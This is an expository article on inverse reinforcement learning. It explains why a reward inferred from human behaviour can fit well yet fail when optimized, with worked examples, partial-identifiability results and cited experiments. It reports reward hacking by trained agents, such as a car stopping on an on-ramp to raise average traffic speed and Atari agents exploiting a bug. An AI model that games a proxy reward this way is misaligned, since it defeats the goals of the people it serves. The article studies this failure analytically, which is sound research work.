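# Why an inferred reward that fits observed behavior can still fail when it is optimized

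## How a reward is inferred from behavior and how its fit is checked

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone wants from a record of what they did. The result is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each action a person could take in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behavior that earns as much reward as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave IRL its standard form in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Rudolf Kálmán had posed a version of the problem in 1964 as "inverse optimal control", according to *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023).

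The Google Maps work is also an example of the whole process. Engineers took trips that people had made with navigation on, inferred a reward for each stretch of road in a network of about 200 million states, and used these rewards to provide directions. Each time a user asks for a route, a graph search optimizes the inferred reward by looking for the path with the highest total.

How accurate an inferred reward needs to be depends on its use. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that someone who only wants to copy a demonstrator doesn't need the reward to match the demonstrator's real intentions, as long as the copy behaves well. The match does matter to someone who wants to know those intentions, and to anyone who gives the reward to a strong optimizer, even if they only set out to copy the demonstrator.

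### States, policies and return

Take a driver crossing a city. The state $s$ is everything relevant about the present situation, here the current road segment and the destination. The action $a$ is the next turn. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, so it is a complete description of how the driver behaves. The reward $R(s,a)$ is a number for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the return is the sum of rewards along the way, with later rewards counting for less:

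$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and the expectation averages over chance in the policy and in the world.

There is a second way to write the return, and most of the argument about optimized rewards rests on it. Instead of following the driver through time, count how often each state and action comes up, discounting late visits in the same way. This count is the occupancy measure of the policy:

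$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s, a_t = a)$$

Swapping the order of the two sums gives $J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$. The entries of $\eta^\pi$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so multiplying them by $1-\gamma$ gives a probability distribution $d^\pi$.

With $\gamma = 0.9$ the entries add up to 10. A driver who spends 70% of the discounted time on roads worth 1 and the rest on roads worth 0 has an average reward of 0.7 and a return of 7.

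The return is therefore the average reward under the occupancy measure, times a constant. A reward value at a place the policy never goes has no effect on that policy's return, however wrong the value is. (Skalse and Abate define the occupancy measure over transitions, which include the next state. The shorter version does the same work as long as the environment stays fixed.)

### From demonstrations to a reward

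The input to IRL is a set of demonstrations, each a sequence of states and actions. Most methods also assume knowledge of how actions change the state. IRL then looks for a reward that explains the demonstrations. This requires a behavioral model, an assumed rule that links a person's reward to their choices, because without one the choices are not evidence about the reward.

The simplest behavioral model is perfect optimality, which Ng and Russell assumed. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. A perfectly optimal driver only ever takes actions with the highest $Q^*$. One wrong turn refutes this model, so many methods use logit choice instead, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

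$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\right)}$$

Better actions are more likely here, but no action has probability zero. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better action. If two turns differ in value by 1, a driver with $\beta = 1$ takes the better turn 73% of the time, and a driver with $\beta = 5$ takes it more than 99% of the time. In the related maximum causal entropy model, people maximize reward plus a bonus for behaving randomly. Its formula has the same form, with a slightly different $Q$.

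Fitting then works by trial and correction. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a template that covers many of the methods: start with a guess at the reward, solve for the behavior that this reward would produce, compare it with the demonstrations, adjust the reward to shrink the difference, and repeat. A common measure of the difference is the likelihood. In *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the quantity to maximize is

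$$\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the reward, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy that the behavioral model derives from that reward. Many different rewards can fit the same behavior equally well, so each method also needs some way of choosing among them.

The sum covers only demonstrated states and actions, but it still partly constrains the reward elsewhere. If the inferred reward were very large at the end of a side street, the model would predict that drivers turn into it, and the fit would worsen each time one drove past. The roads that drivers don't take are therefore evidence about the reward, but this evidence is indirect because it depends on the behavioral model being right about how people weigh distant rewards, and on the driver having had the same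 options as whatever later optimizes the reward.

The same machinery handles another kind of data, in which a person looks at two short stretches of behavior and says which is better. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, sets out the usual version, which adds up the reward along each stretch and applies the logit formula to the two totals:

$$P(h \text{ preferred to } h') = \sigma\left(\sum_{t} r(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{t} r(s'_t,a'_t)\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

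Fitting again means maximizing the likelihood of the recorded choices, but the fit now depends only on the states in the segments that someone chose to show.

### How researchers check the fit

In a simulator whose reward the researchers wrote themselves, they can compare the inferred reward with the true one. Arora and Doshi recommend taking the policy that is optimal for the inferred reward and measuring how much worse it does than the expert under the true reward. With real people, nobody has the true reward, so researchers check the fit against behavior instead. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes how closely the resulting policy imitates the expert from the error in the reward's parameters. Without the true reward, researchers can measure only the first.

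The most common check is held-out likelihood. Researchers fit the reward on some of the demonstrations and measure how much probability the model gives to the actions in the rest. Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Latent Context Help?* with 3,186 real voyages by cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They divided the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells, and at each step a ship could stay put or move to a neighboring cell. The test covered 62,127 decisions by 41 ships that were absent from the training data. The average log-likelihood per decision was −1.90 for guessing evenly among the available moves, −1.76 for a reward linear in the observed features, and −1.49 for a more flexible nonlinear reward. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 15%, 17% and about 23% on the move the ship actually made.

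New ships are a fairly demanding test of whether the model works for other captains, but the test still only includes states where some captain took a ship.

Next-move scoring puts the model back on the real ship's track before every prediction, so its errors never build up. When Vaidheeswaran and colleagues used the rewards to generate whole routes in the same study, the ranking reversed. The linear reward, which had been worse at predicting the next move, gave the most realistic routes, though in the examples shown they never ended at the goal. The nonlinear reward gave routes 12 to 14 times too long.

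A second check measures how often the model picks the same action as the person. In *Hybrid-AIRL*, Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2025) define this as the percentage of visited states in which the two agree, and apply it to a large archive of online poker games. Players who fold never show their cards, so the data contain no folds, and the percentage covers only the hands in which someone called, raised or checked. Arora and Doshi raise a different concern, that a disagreement in a single state may ruin the task while barely changing the percentage.

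The Google Maps check is stricter because the whole route has to match. The global model matched 50% of trips exactly, compared with 43% for the better of two hand-designed baselines. This check comes closer to the optimum than the others because a recommended route is itself the result of a search. However, it covers only trips that someone made, and a mismatch is hard to interpret because a route counts as a miss whether the traveler would have preferred it or hated it.

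Feature matching assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as distance or ice thickness. The return is then the same weighted sum of each feature's discounted total, so two policies with the same totals have the same return whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this fact to find a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, even if the method never recovers that reward. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give a short proof that if the weight vector has length at most 1 and the feature totals differ by at most $\epsilon$, the returns differ by at most $\epsilon$.

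If a policy's feature totals match the demonstrator's, it is guaranteed to earn the same true reward, provided that the true reward is a weighted sum of those features. The guarantee applies only to the policy with the matching totals. The check samples the demonstrated states and the states that the fitted policy visits, but compares only their feature totals, so it can miss differences that matter. For example, a ship that always sails through half a meter of ice has the same average ice thickness as one that splits its time equally between open water and a full meter of ice, but if the hull fails at 80 centimeters, only the second ship is damaged. A match on the training data is also not independent evidence for a linear reward fitted under the maximum causal entropy model, because likelihood training stops improving exactly when the totals match.

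The last of the usual checks is to run the policy trained alongside the reward and see how it performs. Many current methods alternate between training the reward to distinguish the expert's behavior from the policy's and training the policy to earn the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) ran fitted agents in a pedestrian task for 200 episodes per participant and compared the results with eight held-out episodes from the same person. The participants succeeded 52% of the time and collided 45% of the time. The reward-learning agents' success rates were 8 to 27 percentage points higher, which the scoring counted as error because the aim was to resemble the person.

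This check does sample states that the policy reached on its own. But the policy was trained on a reward that kept changing, so its success may not be due to the final version. The method of Silue and colleagues also trains the policy directly on the expert's actions, and they note that the setting that produces the best policy may not produce the best reward for training a separate agent. Testing how well the reward trains a separate agent requires training a new policy while the reward is held fixed, a test they describe as missing from much earlier work.

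### What it would mean to certify the optimum

Write $R$ for the true reward, $\hat R$ for the inferred one, and $d_{\mathcal D}$ for the distribution of states and actions in the demonstrations. Held-out likelihood estimates an average:

$$\text{fit} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_{\mathcal D}}\left[\log \pi_{\hat R}(a \mid s)\right]$$

An optimizer instead looks for the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest return under $\hat R$ among all the policies available to it. In Van Roy's geometric picture, the distributions that policies can produce form a region, the reward is an arrow, and optimizing means going to the point of the region farthest in the arrow's direction. The search for this single point covers the whole region, whereas the fit is an average over the states people visited.

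Even when the true reward is known, a high overall correlation with it can miss disagreements about the highest-scoring responses. *IR$^3$* (2026) reconstructed known rewards for language-model responses, and the rank correlation with the true reward averaged about 0.87. To check for disagreements at the top, it also measured how far the two rewards agreed on which responses belonged in the top 10%, and the overlap averaged 91%. That is reassuring for the top tenth as a group, but a strong optimizer searches for the single best response, and the two rewards may still disagree about which one that is.

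What matters at the optimum is regret, the true return lost by following $\hat\pi$ instead of the best policy $\pi^*$:

$$\text{regret}(\hat\pi) = J_R(\pi^*) - J_R(\hat\pi)$$

Certifying the optimum means deriving an upper bound $\epsilon$ on the regret from the evidence and stated assumptions. The bound must be small enough to be informative. For example, if true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, no policy can have regret above 100, so a bound of 100 adds no information.

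A little algebra shows what such a bound requires. By definition $\hat\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi^*$ under the inferred reward. Adding and subtracting the inferred returns of both policies then gives

$$\text{regret}(\hat\pi) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi^*}}\left[R - \hat R\right] + \mathbb{E}_{d^{\hat\pi}}\left[\hat R - R\right]\right)$$

with both rewards on the same scale. The first term is how far $\hat R$ undervalues the places where the best policy goes. If the demonstrators are good at what they do, their data have some bearing on it. The second term is how far $\hat R$ overvalues the places where its own optimum goes, and demonstrations bear on that directly only to the extent that people went there too.

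## How an optimizer leaves the states that the demonstrations cover

The argument that a good fit does not certify the optimum has four premises.

1. Researchers measure fit in situations that people reached.
2. An inferred reward can fit well in those situations and be badly wrong in others.
3. An optimizer goes to whatever the inferred reward rates highest among everything it can reach, and with enough reach this lies outside what people demonstrated.
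4. The inferred reward can be so much too high there that the outcome is worse than what people were already achieving.

If all four can hold at once, fit alone implies no useful bound on regret. A single consistent case is enough to establish this. Predicting that the optimum will be bad is a stronger claim, because it also requires showing that such cases are common.

### A worked example

Suppose a farmer spreads $x$ bags of fertilizer on a field, and the true reward is $R(x) = 10x - x^2$. The reward rises to 25 at five bags and then falls, because too much fertilizer harms the crop. The observed farmers can choose only one, two or three bags, with rewards of 9, 16 and 21.

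The least-squares line for these three values is $\hat R(x) = 3.33 + 6x$. Its correlation with the true reward over the three amounts is 0.995. An analyst can't see the three values, but fitting a line to the farmers' choices gives nearly the same slope.

Suppose the farmers follow the logit rule at a temperature of 10 ($\beta = 0.1$), so their choices are quite noisy. Offered one bag or two, they take two 66.8% of the time, while the line predicts 64.6%. Offered two or three, they take three 62.2% of the time, and the line again predicts 64.6%. Offered one or three, they take three 76.9% of the time, as the line predicts. The predictions are all within about 2.5 percentage points of the true rates, and errors that small are hard to detect. Distinguishing 66.8% from 64.6% at two standard errors takes roughly 1,800 choices between one bag and two, and detecting the error for two against three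 takes about as many.

Steinhardt and Evans give a starker example of a large mistake that hardly affects the fit. Someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the actions correctly. A model that includes the real goal could predict all of them correctly, but a few small errors elsewhere would drop its accuracy below 99%.

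The fitted line rises forever, so its optimum is always the largest amount available:

| Most bags available | Inferred reward of that amount | True reward of that amount | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.3 | 21 | 0 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 24 | 0 |
| 5 | 33.3 | 25 | 0 |
| 7 | 45.3 | 21 | 4 |
| 10 | 63.3 | 0 | 25 |
| 20 | 123.3 | −200 | 225 |

With four bags available, optimizing the line yields a true reward of 24, which is better than anything the farmers demonstrated. With more than seven, the result is worse than their best demonstration. With twenty, the inferred reward is 123, but the true reward is −200.

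The fit is the same in every row because it depends only on choices among one, two and three bags. The number of bags the optimizer can get determines whether that fit is adequate or disastrous.

### What a good fit leaves open

Premise 1, that researchers measure fit where people went, needs a qualification, because the options people pass up, such as the roads drivers don't take, are also evidence. If the farmers had had twenty bags in the barn and still spread three, the line would be untenable, because it predicts that they would prefer twenty bags to three by about 27,000 to 1. The data contain no evidence about twenty bags only because nobody had that option. The premise therefore matters most for options that people lacked, didn't know about or couldn't carry out, and a system more capable than its demonstrators adds such options.

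Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build premise 2 into their definition of a proxy, a reward that stands in for the true one. They require only that the two rewards correlate over the states and actions visited by a base policy such as ordinary human driving. The two may differ by any amount where the base policy rarely or never goes. The fertilizer line fits this definition, and so does a learned reward that predicts well on the kind of data it came from.

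More choices among the same three amounts would show that the line is wrong, but they would not determine the reward for twenty bags. Adding $0.1(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$ to the true reward leaves it unchanged at one, two and three bags but raises it from −200 to 381 at twenty.

Most current methods use neural networks rather than straight lines, but a network's predictions curve mainly where it has data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies networks built from ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and a straight line above it. The paper proves that such a network's predictions approach a straight line along any direction away from the origin. In its experiments, this happened almost immediately outside the training range, where a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the predictions.

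Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks on $x^2$ between −3 and 3. All of them fit the curve well inside that range but departed from it just outside. One network, which used GELU units (a smoother relative of ReLU common in language models), returned about 1,100 at $x = 200$ instead of the correct 40,000. In the fertilizer case, a network that matched the true reward exactly up to three bags and then kept its final slope of 4 would still assign twenty bags a reward of 89.

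Both groups trained their networks on the values of a function, whereas a reward network learns from choices or comparisons. Reward networks plausibly extrapolate in the same way, but these experiments don't show it directly. Not all networks keep climbing, either. In tests by Rocha and colleagues, networks with sigmoid units, whose output is bounded, leveled off. Rocha and colleagues also discuss work by Kang and colleagues, who found on eight datasets that the outputs of networks with high-dimensional inputs drift toward a constant as the inputs become less familiar.

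If the reward network's output drifted toward a constant on unfamiliar inputs, it would rate twenty bags as roughly average and the optimizer would choose three. This would protect the farmer, even though the rating for twenty bags would still be far too high. However, a general tendency across unfamiliar inputs is weak evidence about the particular inputs that an optimizer finds.

### What a more capable optimizer changes

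Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that the optimizer can find and carry out. The policy it ends up with depends on this set:

$$\hat\pi_\Pi = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} J_{\hat R}(\pi)$$

Held-out likelihood is an average over what the demonstrators did, so it doesn't depend on $\Pi$. If a developer swaps in a better optimizer, the reward's validation score stays the same, but the optimum moves.

Arbital's *Context disaster*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, describes this problem as "more options, more problems". Take a narrow set of policies $\Pi_1$ and a wider set $\Pi_2$ that contains it, and let zero be the value of never running the system. Leaving aside uncertainty about outcomes, the problem arises when

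$$J_R(\hat\pi_{\Pi_1}) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad J_R(\hat\pi_{\Pi_2}) < 0$$

Widening the set can never lower the highest inferred return, because the old optimum is still available, but it can lower the true return of the option the optimizer chooses. In the fertilizer example, $\Pi_1$ could be the amounts up to four bags and $\Pi_2$ the amounts up to twenty. *Context disaster* notes that the most extreme values of a function are often at a corner of the space of inputs, so the new optimum is unlikely to be close to the old one.

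Extra bags add actions, but the set of possible plans also grows when the optimizer can plan further ahead. With four options at each step, there are 256 plans of four steps and more than a million plans of ten steps, and demonstrators will have followed few of them. A long plan can also exploit a small error many times. If the inferred reward for some state is too high by 0.1, a plan that returns there a thousand times has a total reward that is too high by 100, ignoring discounting. Better search has a similar effect even in an unchanged environment, because it finds policies that a weaker optimizer would miss.

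None of this shows premise 4, that the new optimum is worse. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* argues that maximizing an estimate tends to select places where the estimate is too high, but concedes that nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions under which this happens. It also gives a counterexample from the researcher Scott Garrabrant. If the estimate and the true value follow a joint normal distribution with positive correlation, choosing the highest estimate is still the best way to get a high true value. With a correlation of 0.995, an option 10 standard deviations above average on the estimate has an expected true value 9.95 standard deviations above average.

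The fertilizer line has the same correlation, yet optimizing it over twenty bags gives a disastrous result. Garrabrant's case avoids this under the assumption that one relationship between estimate and truth holds for all the options, including the extreme ones. A correlation among ordinary options can't confirm that assumption.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested the effect of capability by holding a flawed reward fixed and strengthening the optimizer. They wrote nine flawed rewards for simulations of traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and an Atari game, and paired each with a "true" reward. They mostly varied the size of the trained network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. True reward fell as capability rose in five of the nine cases, abruptly in four of them.

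In one of the traffic cases, a network controlled a car joining a highway and earned reward for the average speed of all vehicles, although the true goal was short commutes. Smaller networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. Stopping raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway no longer braked, but the passengers in the stopped car never reached their destination.

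Other ways of strengthening the optimizer had similar effects. Finer control over acceleration left the flawed reward about the same and lowered the true one. In the Atari game, longer training raised both rewards at first, then lowered the true one. More testing for infections gave the pandemic policy better information, but its true reward fell slightly.

More capability can also help. In another version of the Atari game, a plane earned reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, lived longer and collected more points by passing checkpoints, so the true reward rose as well. (Some agents did find a bug that froze the plane safely at the start of the level.)

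Pan and colleagues wrote the flawed rewards by hand to study this failure, so their result of five out of nine doesn't estimate how often inferred rewards fail. The experiments are better evidence that greater capability alone can turn an acceptable result into a bad one, because the reward stayed the same within each case.

Laidlaw and colleagues studied simulations of traffic, a pandemic and glucose control, as well as a language model trained on human feedback. They found that the flawed and true rewards correlated under an ordinary base policy. After optimization, the correlation broke down and the true reward was lower than under the base policy. This evidence is only partly independent of Pan and colleagues' work, because the first three simulations come from the benchmark they had built.

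Trying the reward with a weak optimizer first gives no statistical guarantee about how it will perform with a stronger one. Arbital compares this to sampling one barrel to learn about another, which can still be informative if the two barrels are alike. The abrupt falls in true reward suggest that even a small difference in capability can make the two optimizers behave differently. In the highway case, smaller networks merged politely, with no sign that a larger one would park on the ramp.

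### Between imitation and extrapolation

Under these premises, the demonstrations are evidence about an inferred reward's optimum only if that optimum stays within demonstrated behavior, where optimizing the reward adds little to imitation. But people usually want a reward so that they can go beyond the demonstrations.

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a machine to mimic that person. To do better than the person, the machine needs a model of the person's mistakes, which determines which parts of the behavior to keep. He argues that simple models of mistakes may be good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

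A reward can add more within demonstrated behavior than the dilemma suggests. When all three amounts are available, the farmers choose three bags only 52% of the time, and their average true reward is 17.5. An optimizer using the fitted line always chooses three bags and gets 21. This gain comes from removing noise, without leaving the data. As Christiano's argument implies, it depends on the analyst being right that the choices of one and two bags were mistakes.

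The dilemma also overstates the danger of going beyond the demonstrations. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) learned rewards from poor demonstrations ranked from worst to best. They fitted a reward that explained the ranking, whereas an ordinary IRL method fits one that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, which ties the result to the demonstrator's level. In Atari games and simulated robot running tasks, policies trained on these rewards often performed more than twice as well as the best demonstration.

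This is the best evidence that inferred rewards can work well beyond the demonstrations, but the conditions were favorable. For the robots, the researchers ranked the demonstrations using the true reward and added a hand-written penalty for large joint forces. The robots also had to run forward as fast as possible without falling, so following the trend from slow to less slow keeps improving behavior far past the demonstrations. The fitted line for fertilizer would also have worked if more fertilizer were always better.

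A theorem from some of the same researchers makes clear what success requires. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, consider an inferred reward that is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The learned policy is guaranteed to beat the demonstrations $\mathcal D$ if

$$J_R(\pi^*) - J_R(\mathcal D) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\max_s |R(s) - \hat R(s)|}{1-\gamma}$$

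The left side is how far the demonstrations fall short of the best policy. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference in any feature's discounted total between the best policy and the learned one. The maximum is over every state, including those nobody visited. For the fertilizer line, the largest error is 0.67 over the demonstrated amounts, 3.3 with a fourth bag available and 323 with twenty. A good fit is evidence only about the error over the demonstrated amounts.

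Modest extensions partly resolve the dilemma, since a fourth bag is both new and safe. The limit in this example is seven bags, but nobody can work that out from choices among one, two and three without assuming something about the shape of the reward. The optimizer also won't stop at a modest extension unless something holds it near the demonstrated behavior, such as a penalty on how far its occupancy measure departs from that of the demonstrators.

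Behavior can be new as a whole even when each of its parts is familiar. Someone may never have driven a particular route across a city, even though thousands of people drive each street along it every day. The route's return depends only on the rewards of those streets. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* reports a 16–24% improvement in route quality at global scale, in a setting with this structure. In such problems, an optimizer can choose a new route without leaving the states and actions that the demonstrations cover.

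The same idea can apply within a single state. Suppose the reward for planting a field is one number for the crop plus another for the soil. With ten crops and ten soils there are 100 combinations, and the exact rewards for 19 well-chosen ones determine the other 81. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) summarizes several proofs that a model that is a sum over features generalizes to every combination of the individual feature values in its training data. It also calls the assumption that the model is such a sum restrictive.

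Which combinations count as familiar depends on how the parts interact. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) considers inputs made of a context and two features. If the answer is a sum of one term for each pairing of a feature with the context, a learner that has seen both pairings can handle a new combination of the two features. But suppose two cues signal the same context, and some features have appeared with only one of them. A learner that recognized the cues as equivalent could still handle those features with the other cue, but one that only adds up terms for familiar pairs could not, because it has no term for the new pair.

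Flexible networks have trouble with combinations of features that are missing from the training data, even when the true function is a simple sum. Xu and colleagues proved that ReLU networks can learn a linear function everywhere if the training data extend in all directions, and they found much larger errors when the data covered only some directions. They give the example of an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts.

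An optimizer makes this problem worse because it selects the new combinations that the inferred reward rates highest. Bleach and ammonia each clean a floor, but together they give off a toxic gas. If people have only used them separately, a reward that adds up their benefits fits all the demonstrations but rates the mixture above either one alone, so an optimizer would choose the mixture.

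## Why many rewards fit the same behavior and disagree elsewhere

More choices among one, two and three bags of fertilizer would not have revealed the reward for twenty. Even if researchers could endlessly watch someone who never makes a mistake, in a small world whose workings they know completely, many different rewards would still explain every action.

### The feasible set

Suppose a driver at a junction can turn left to the harbor or right to the mall, and the trip ends when the driver parks. The true reward is 5 for parking at the harbor, 4 for parking at the mall, and 0 for either turn. With $\gamma = 0.9$, turning left has a return of 4.5 and turning right 3.6, so an optimal driver always turns left.

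An inferred reward for this world consists of four numbers: $l$ and $r$ for the two turns, and $h$ and $m$ for parking at the harbor and the mall. It explains the driver's behavior whenever

$$l + 0.9h \ge r + 0.9m$$

A million recorded trips lead to the same inequality as one trip. The rewards that satisfy it make up the feasible set, the set of all reward functions under which the observed behavior would be optimal. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, define it for an expert's policy $\pi^E$ as

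$$\mathcal{R} = \left\{ R : J_R(\pi^E) = \max_\pi J_R(\pi) \right\}$$

(An older definition also required the expert's actions to be the best ones in states that the expert never reaches, which no recording of the expert can confirm.)

The feasible set always contains some useless rewards. One is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Another, which Lazzati and colleagues mention in a footnote, assigns 0 to the expert's action and −1 to any other. This trivial reward fits any expert behavior perfectly because it only restates that behavior as a reward.

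Drivers who choose noisily reveal more about their reward than drivers who always choose optimally. Under logit choice with $\beta = 1$, drivers turn left 71% of the time, and an analyst who knows $\beta$ can calculate from this rate that the difference in return is 0.9. This replaces the inequality with an equation, $l + 0.9h - r - 0.9m = 0.9$, but three of the four numbers can still be chosen freely.

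### Differences that leave the optimum alone

Some differences between these rewards are harmless. Multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies every return by the same number, so the best policy stays the same.

Potential shaping is a less obvious case. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, with $\Phi = 0$ once the trip is over, and let the reward depend on the next state $s'$ as well:

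$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The driver collects a bonus on entering a state with a high $\Phi$ and pays it back on leaving. Along any path, all the added terms cancel except the first:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every policy starts from the same $s_0$, so every return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change. For example, let $\Phi$ be 10 at the harbor and 0 elsewhere. Turning left now earns 9 and parking at the harbor earns −5, for a return of $9 - 4.5 = 4.5$, as before.

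*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) identifies which changes to a reward leave each kind of data the same, assuming unlimited data and a correct behavioral model. For a logit demonstrator with known $\beta$, two rewards produce the same policy exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and changes that preserve each action's expected reward. More rewards fit the behavior of a perfectly optimal demonstrator, because the analyst learns which actions are best but not by how much.

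They conclude that in a fixed environment, the ambiguity of most data sources doesn't matter if you only want an optimal policy. For optimal demonstrators, this assumes that they take each optimal action at least some of the time, which rules out the zero reward. The exception is comparisons without noise. If someone always ranks the harbor above the mall and the mall above staying home, you can't tell from the ranking whether they would give up a sure trip to the mall for a coin flip between the harbor and home. Finding an optimal policy requires this information wherever outcomes depend on chance. Noisy comparisons can provide it because the rate of mistakes shows how large the differences in reward are, but only if the noise has exactly the assumed form.

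If the environment and the available actions stay the same, and the data are rich enough to exclude ties, behavior that is optimal under any reward that fits the data perfectly is also optimal under the true reward.

### What happens when the environment changes

Suppose roadworks close the road to the harbor, and a left turn now leads back to the junction. The driver can still go to the mall for a true return of 3.6, or turn left forever and earn nothing. The table compares five rewards. Before the closure, all five make turning left the best choice, and three of them (the true reward, the shaped one and the one with a single nonzero number) also predict exactly the same rate of left turns for logit drivers with the same $\beta$.

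| Reward | Left turn | Right turn | Park at harbor | Park at mall | Return of circling after closure | Return of going to the mall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Doubled | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Shaped | 9 | 0 | −5 | 4 | 90 | 3.6 |
| Single number | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Trivial | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.9 |

An optimizer that uses any of the last three rewards drives in circles forever. The shaped reward added a bonus of 9 for turning left and subtracted it at the harbor. After the closure, the driver never reaches the harbor, so the optimizer keeps collecting the bonus.

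Turning left at the junction is the most common action in the data, so this failure occurs entirely within the states and actions that the demonstrations cover. Coverage doesn't prevent it because the reward for the left turn was right only in combination with what followed the turn.

Attaching the bonus to arriving at the harbor rather than to turning left would send the optimizer to the mall, because potential shaping, applied to the new road layout, gives no bonus for a left turn that ends at the junction. But no analyst could have inferred from the old data that the bonus should be attached this way. Before the closure, nobody could go from the junction straight back to the junction, so a reward that assigns any number to that transition fits the data equally well.

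When an action's outcome is random, different rewards can also fit the same behavior on transitions that people do experience. Suppose an action leads to a dry road or a flooded one with equal probability, and its true reward is 1 either way. A reward of 11 for the dry road and −9 for the flooded one has the same average, so it predicts the same behavior. If better drainage makes the dry road 90% likely, the average inferred reward rises to 9 while the true average stays at 1.

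Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any expected rewards we choose for the actions whose outcomes have changed, some inferred reward has exactly those values in the new environment and still fits the old behavior as well as the true reward does. Their theorem requires rewards that depend on the next state. Rewards that depend only on the state and action can fail too, as in the junction example, where shaping terms based on the old roads no longer cancel on the new ones.

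Giving the optimizer new actions causes similar problems. Skalse and colleagues find that the reward is effectively unconstrained in states that an optimal demonstrator never visits, except that the reward for entering those states may have to offset the rewards inside them. For example, an inferred reward could assign 1,000 to parking in an abandoned quarry, as long as it also assigned −1,000 to the only road there. After discounting, the detour would have a return of −100, which correctly implies that nobody takes it. But an optimizer that found another way in would get the 1,000 without the penalty.

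### When the data must also reveal where actions lead

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows the environment's dynamics. Lazzati and colleagues study the offline case, in which the analyst has to learn the dynamics as well from a fixed set of recordings. They prove that without full coverage, even infinitely many recordings are not enough to learn the feasible set.

A reward is feasible only if the expert's actions do at least as well as the alternatives, which depends on where the alternatives lead. Suppose every recorded driver turns left and reaches the harbor, and we don't know where the right turn leads. A reward of 5 for parking at the harbor and 6 for parking at the mall is feasible if the right turn also leads to the harbor, but not if it leads to the mall, because then the drivers should have turned right. More recordings of left turns can't show which is true.

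Instead of the feasible set itself, Lazzati and colleagues estimate two sets that enclose it. Let $p'$ range over all the dynamics that agree with the true ones wherever the recordings go, and let $\mathcal{R}_{p'}$ be the feasible set under $p'$. Then

$$\mathcal{R}^{\cap} = \bigcap_{p'} \mathcal{R}_{p'}, \qquad \mathcal{R}^{\cup} = \bigcup_{p'} \mathcal{R}_{p'}$$

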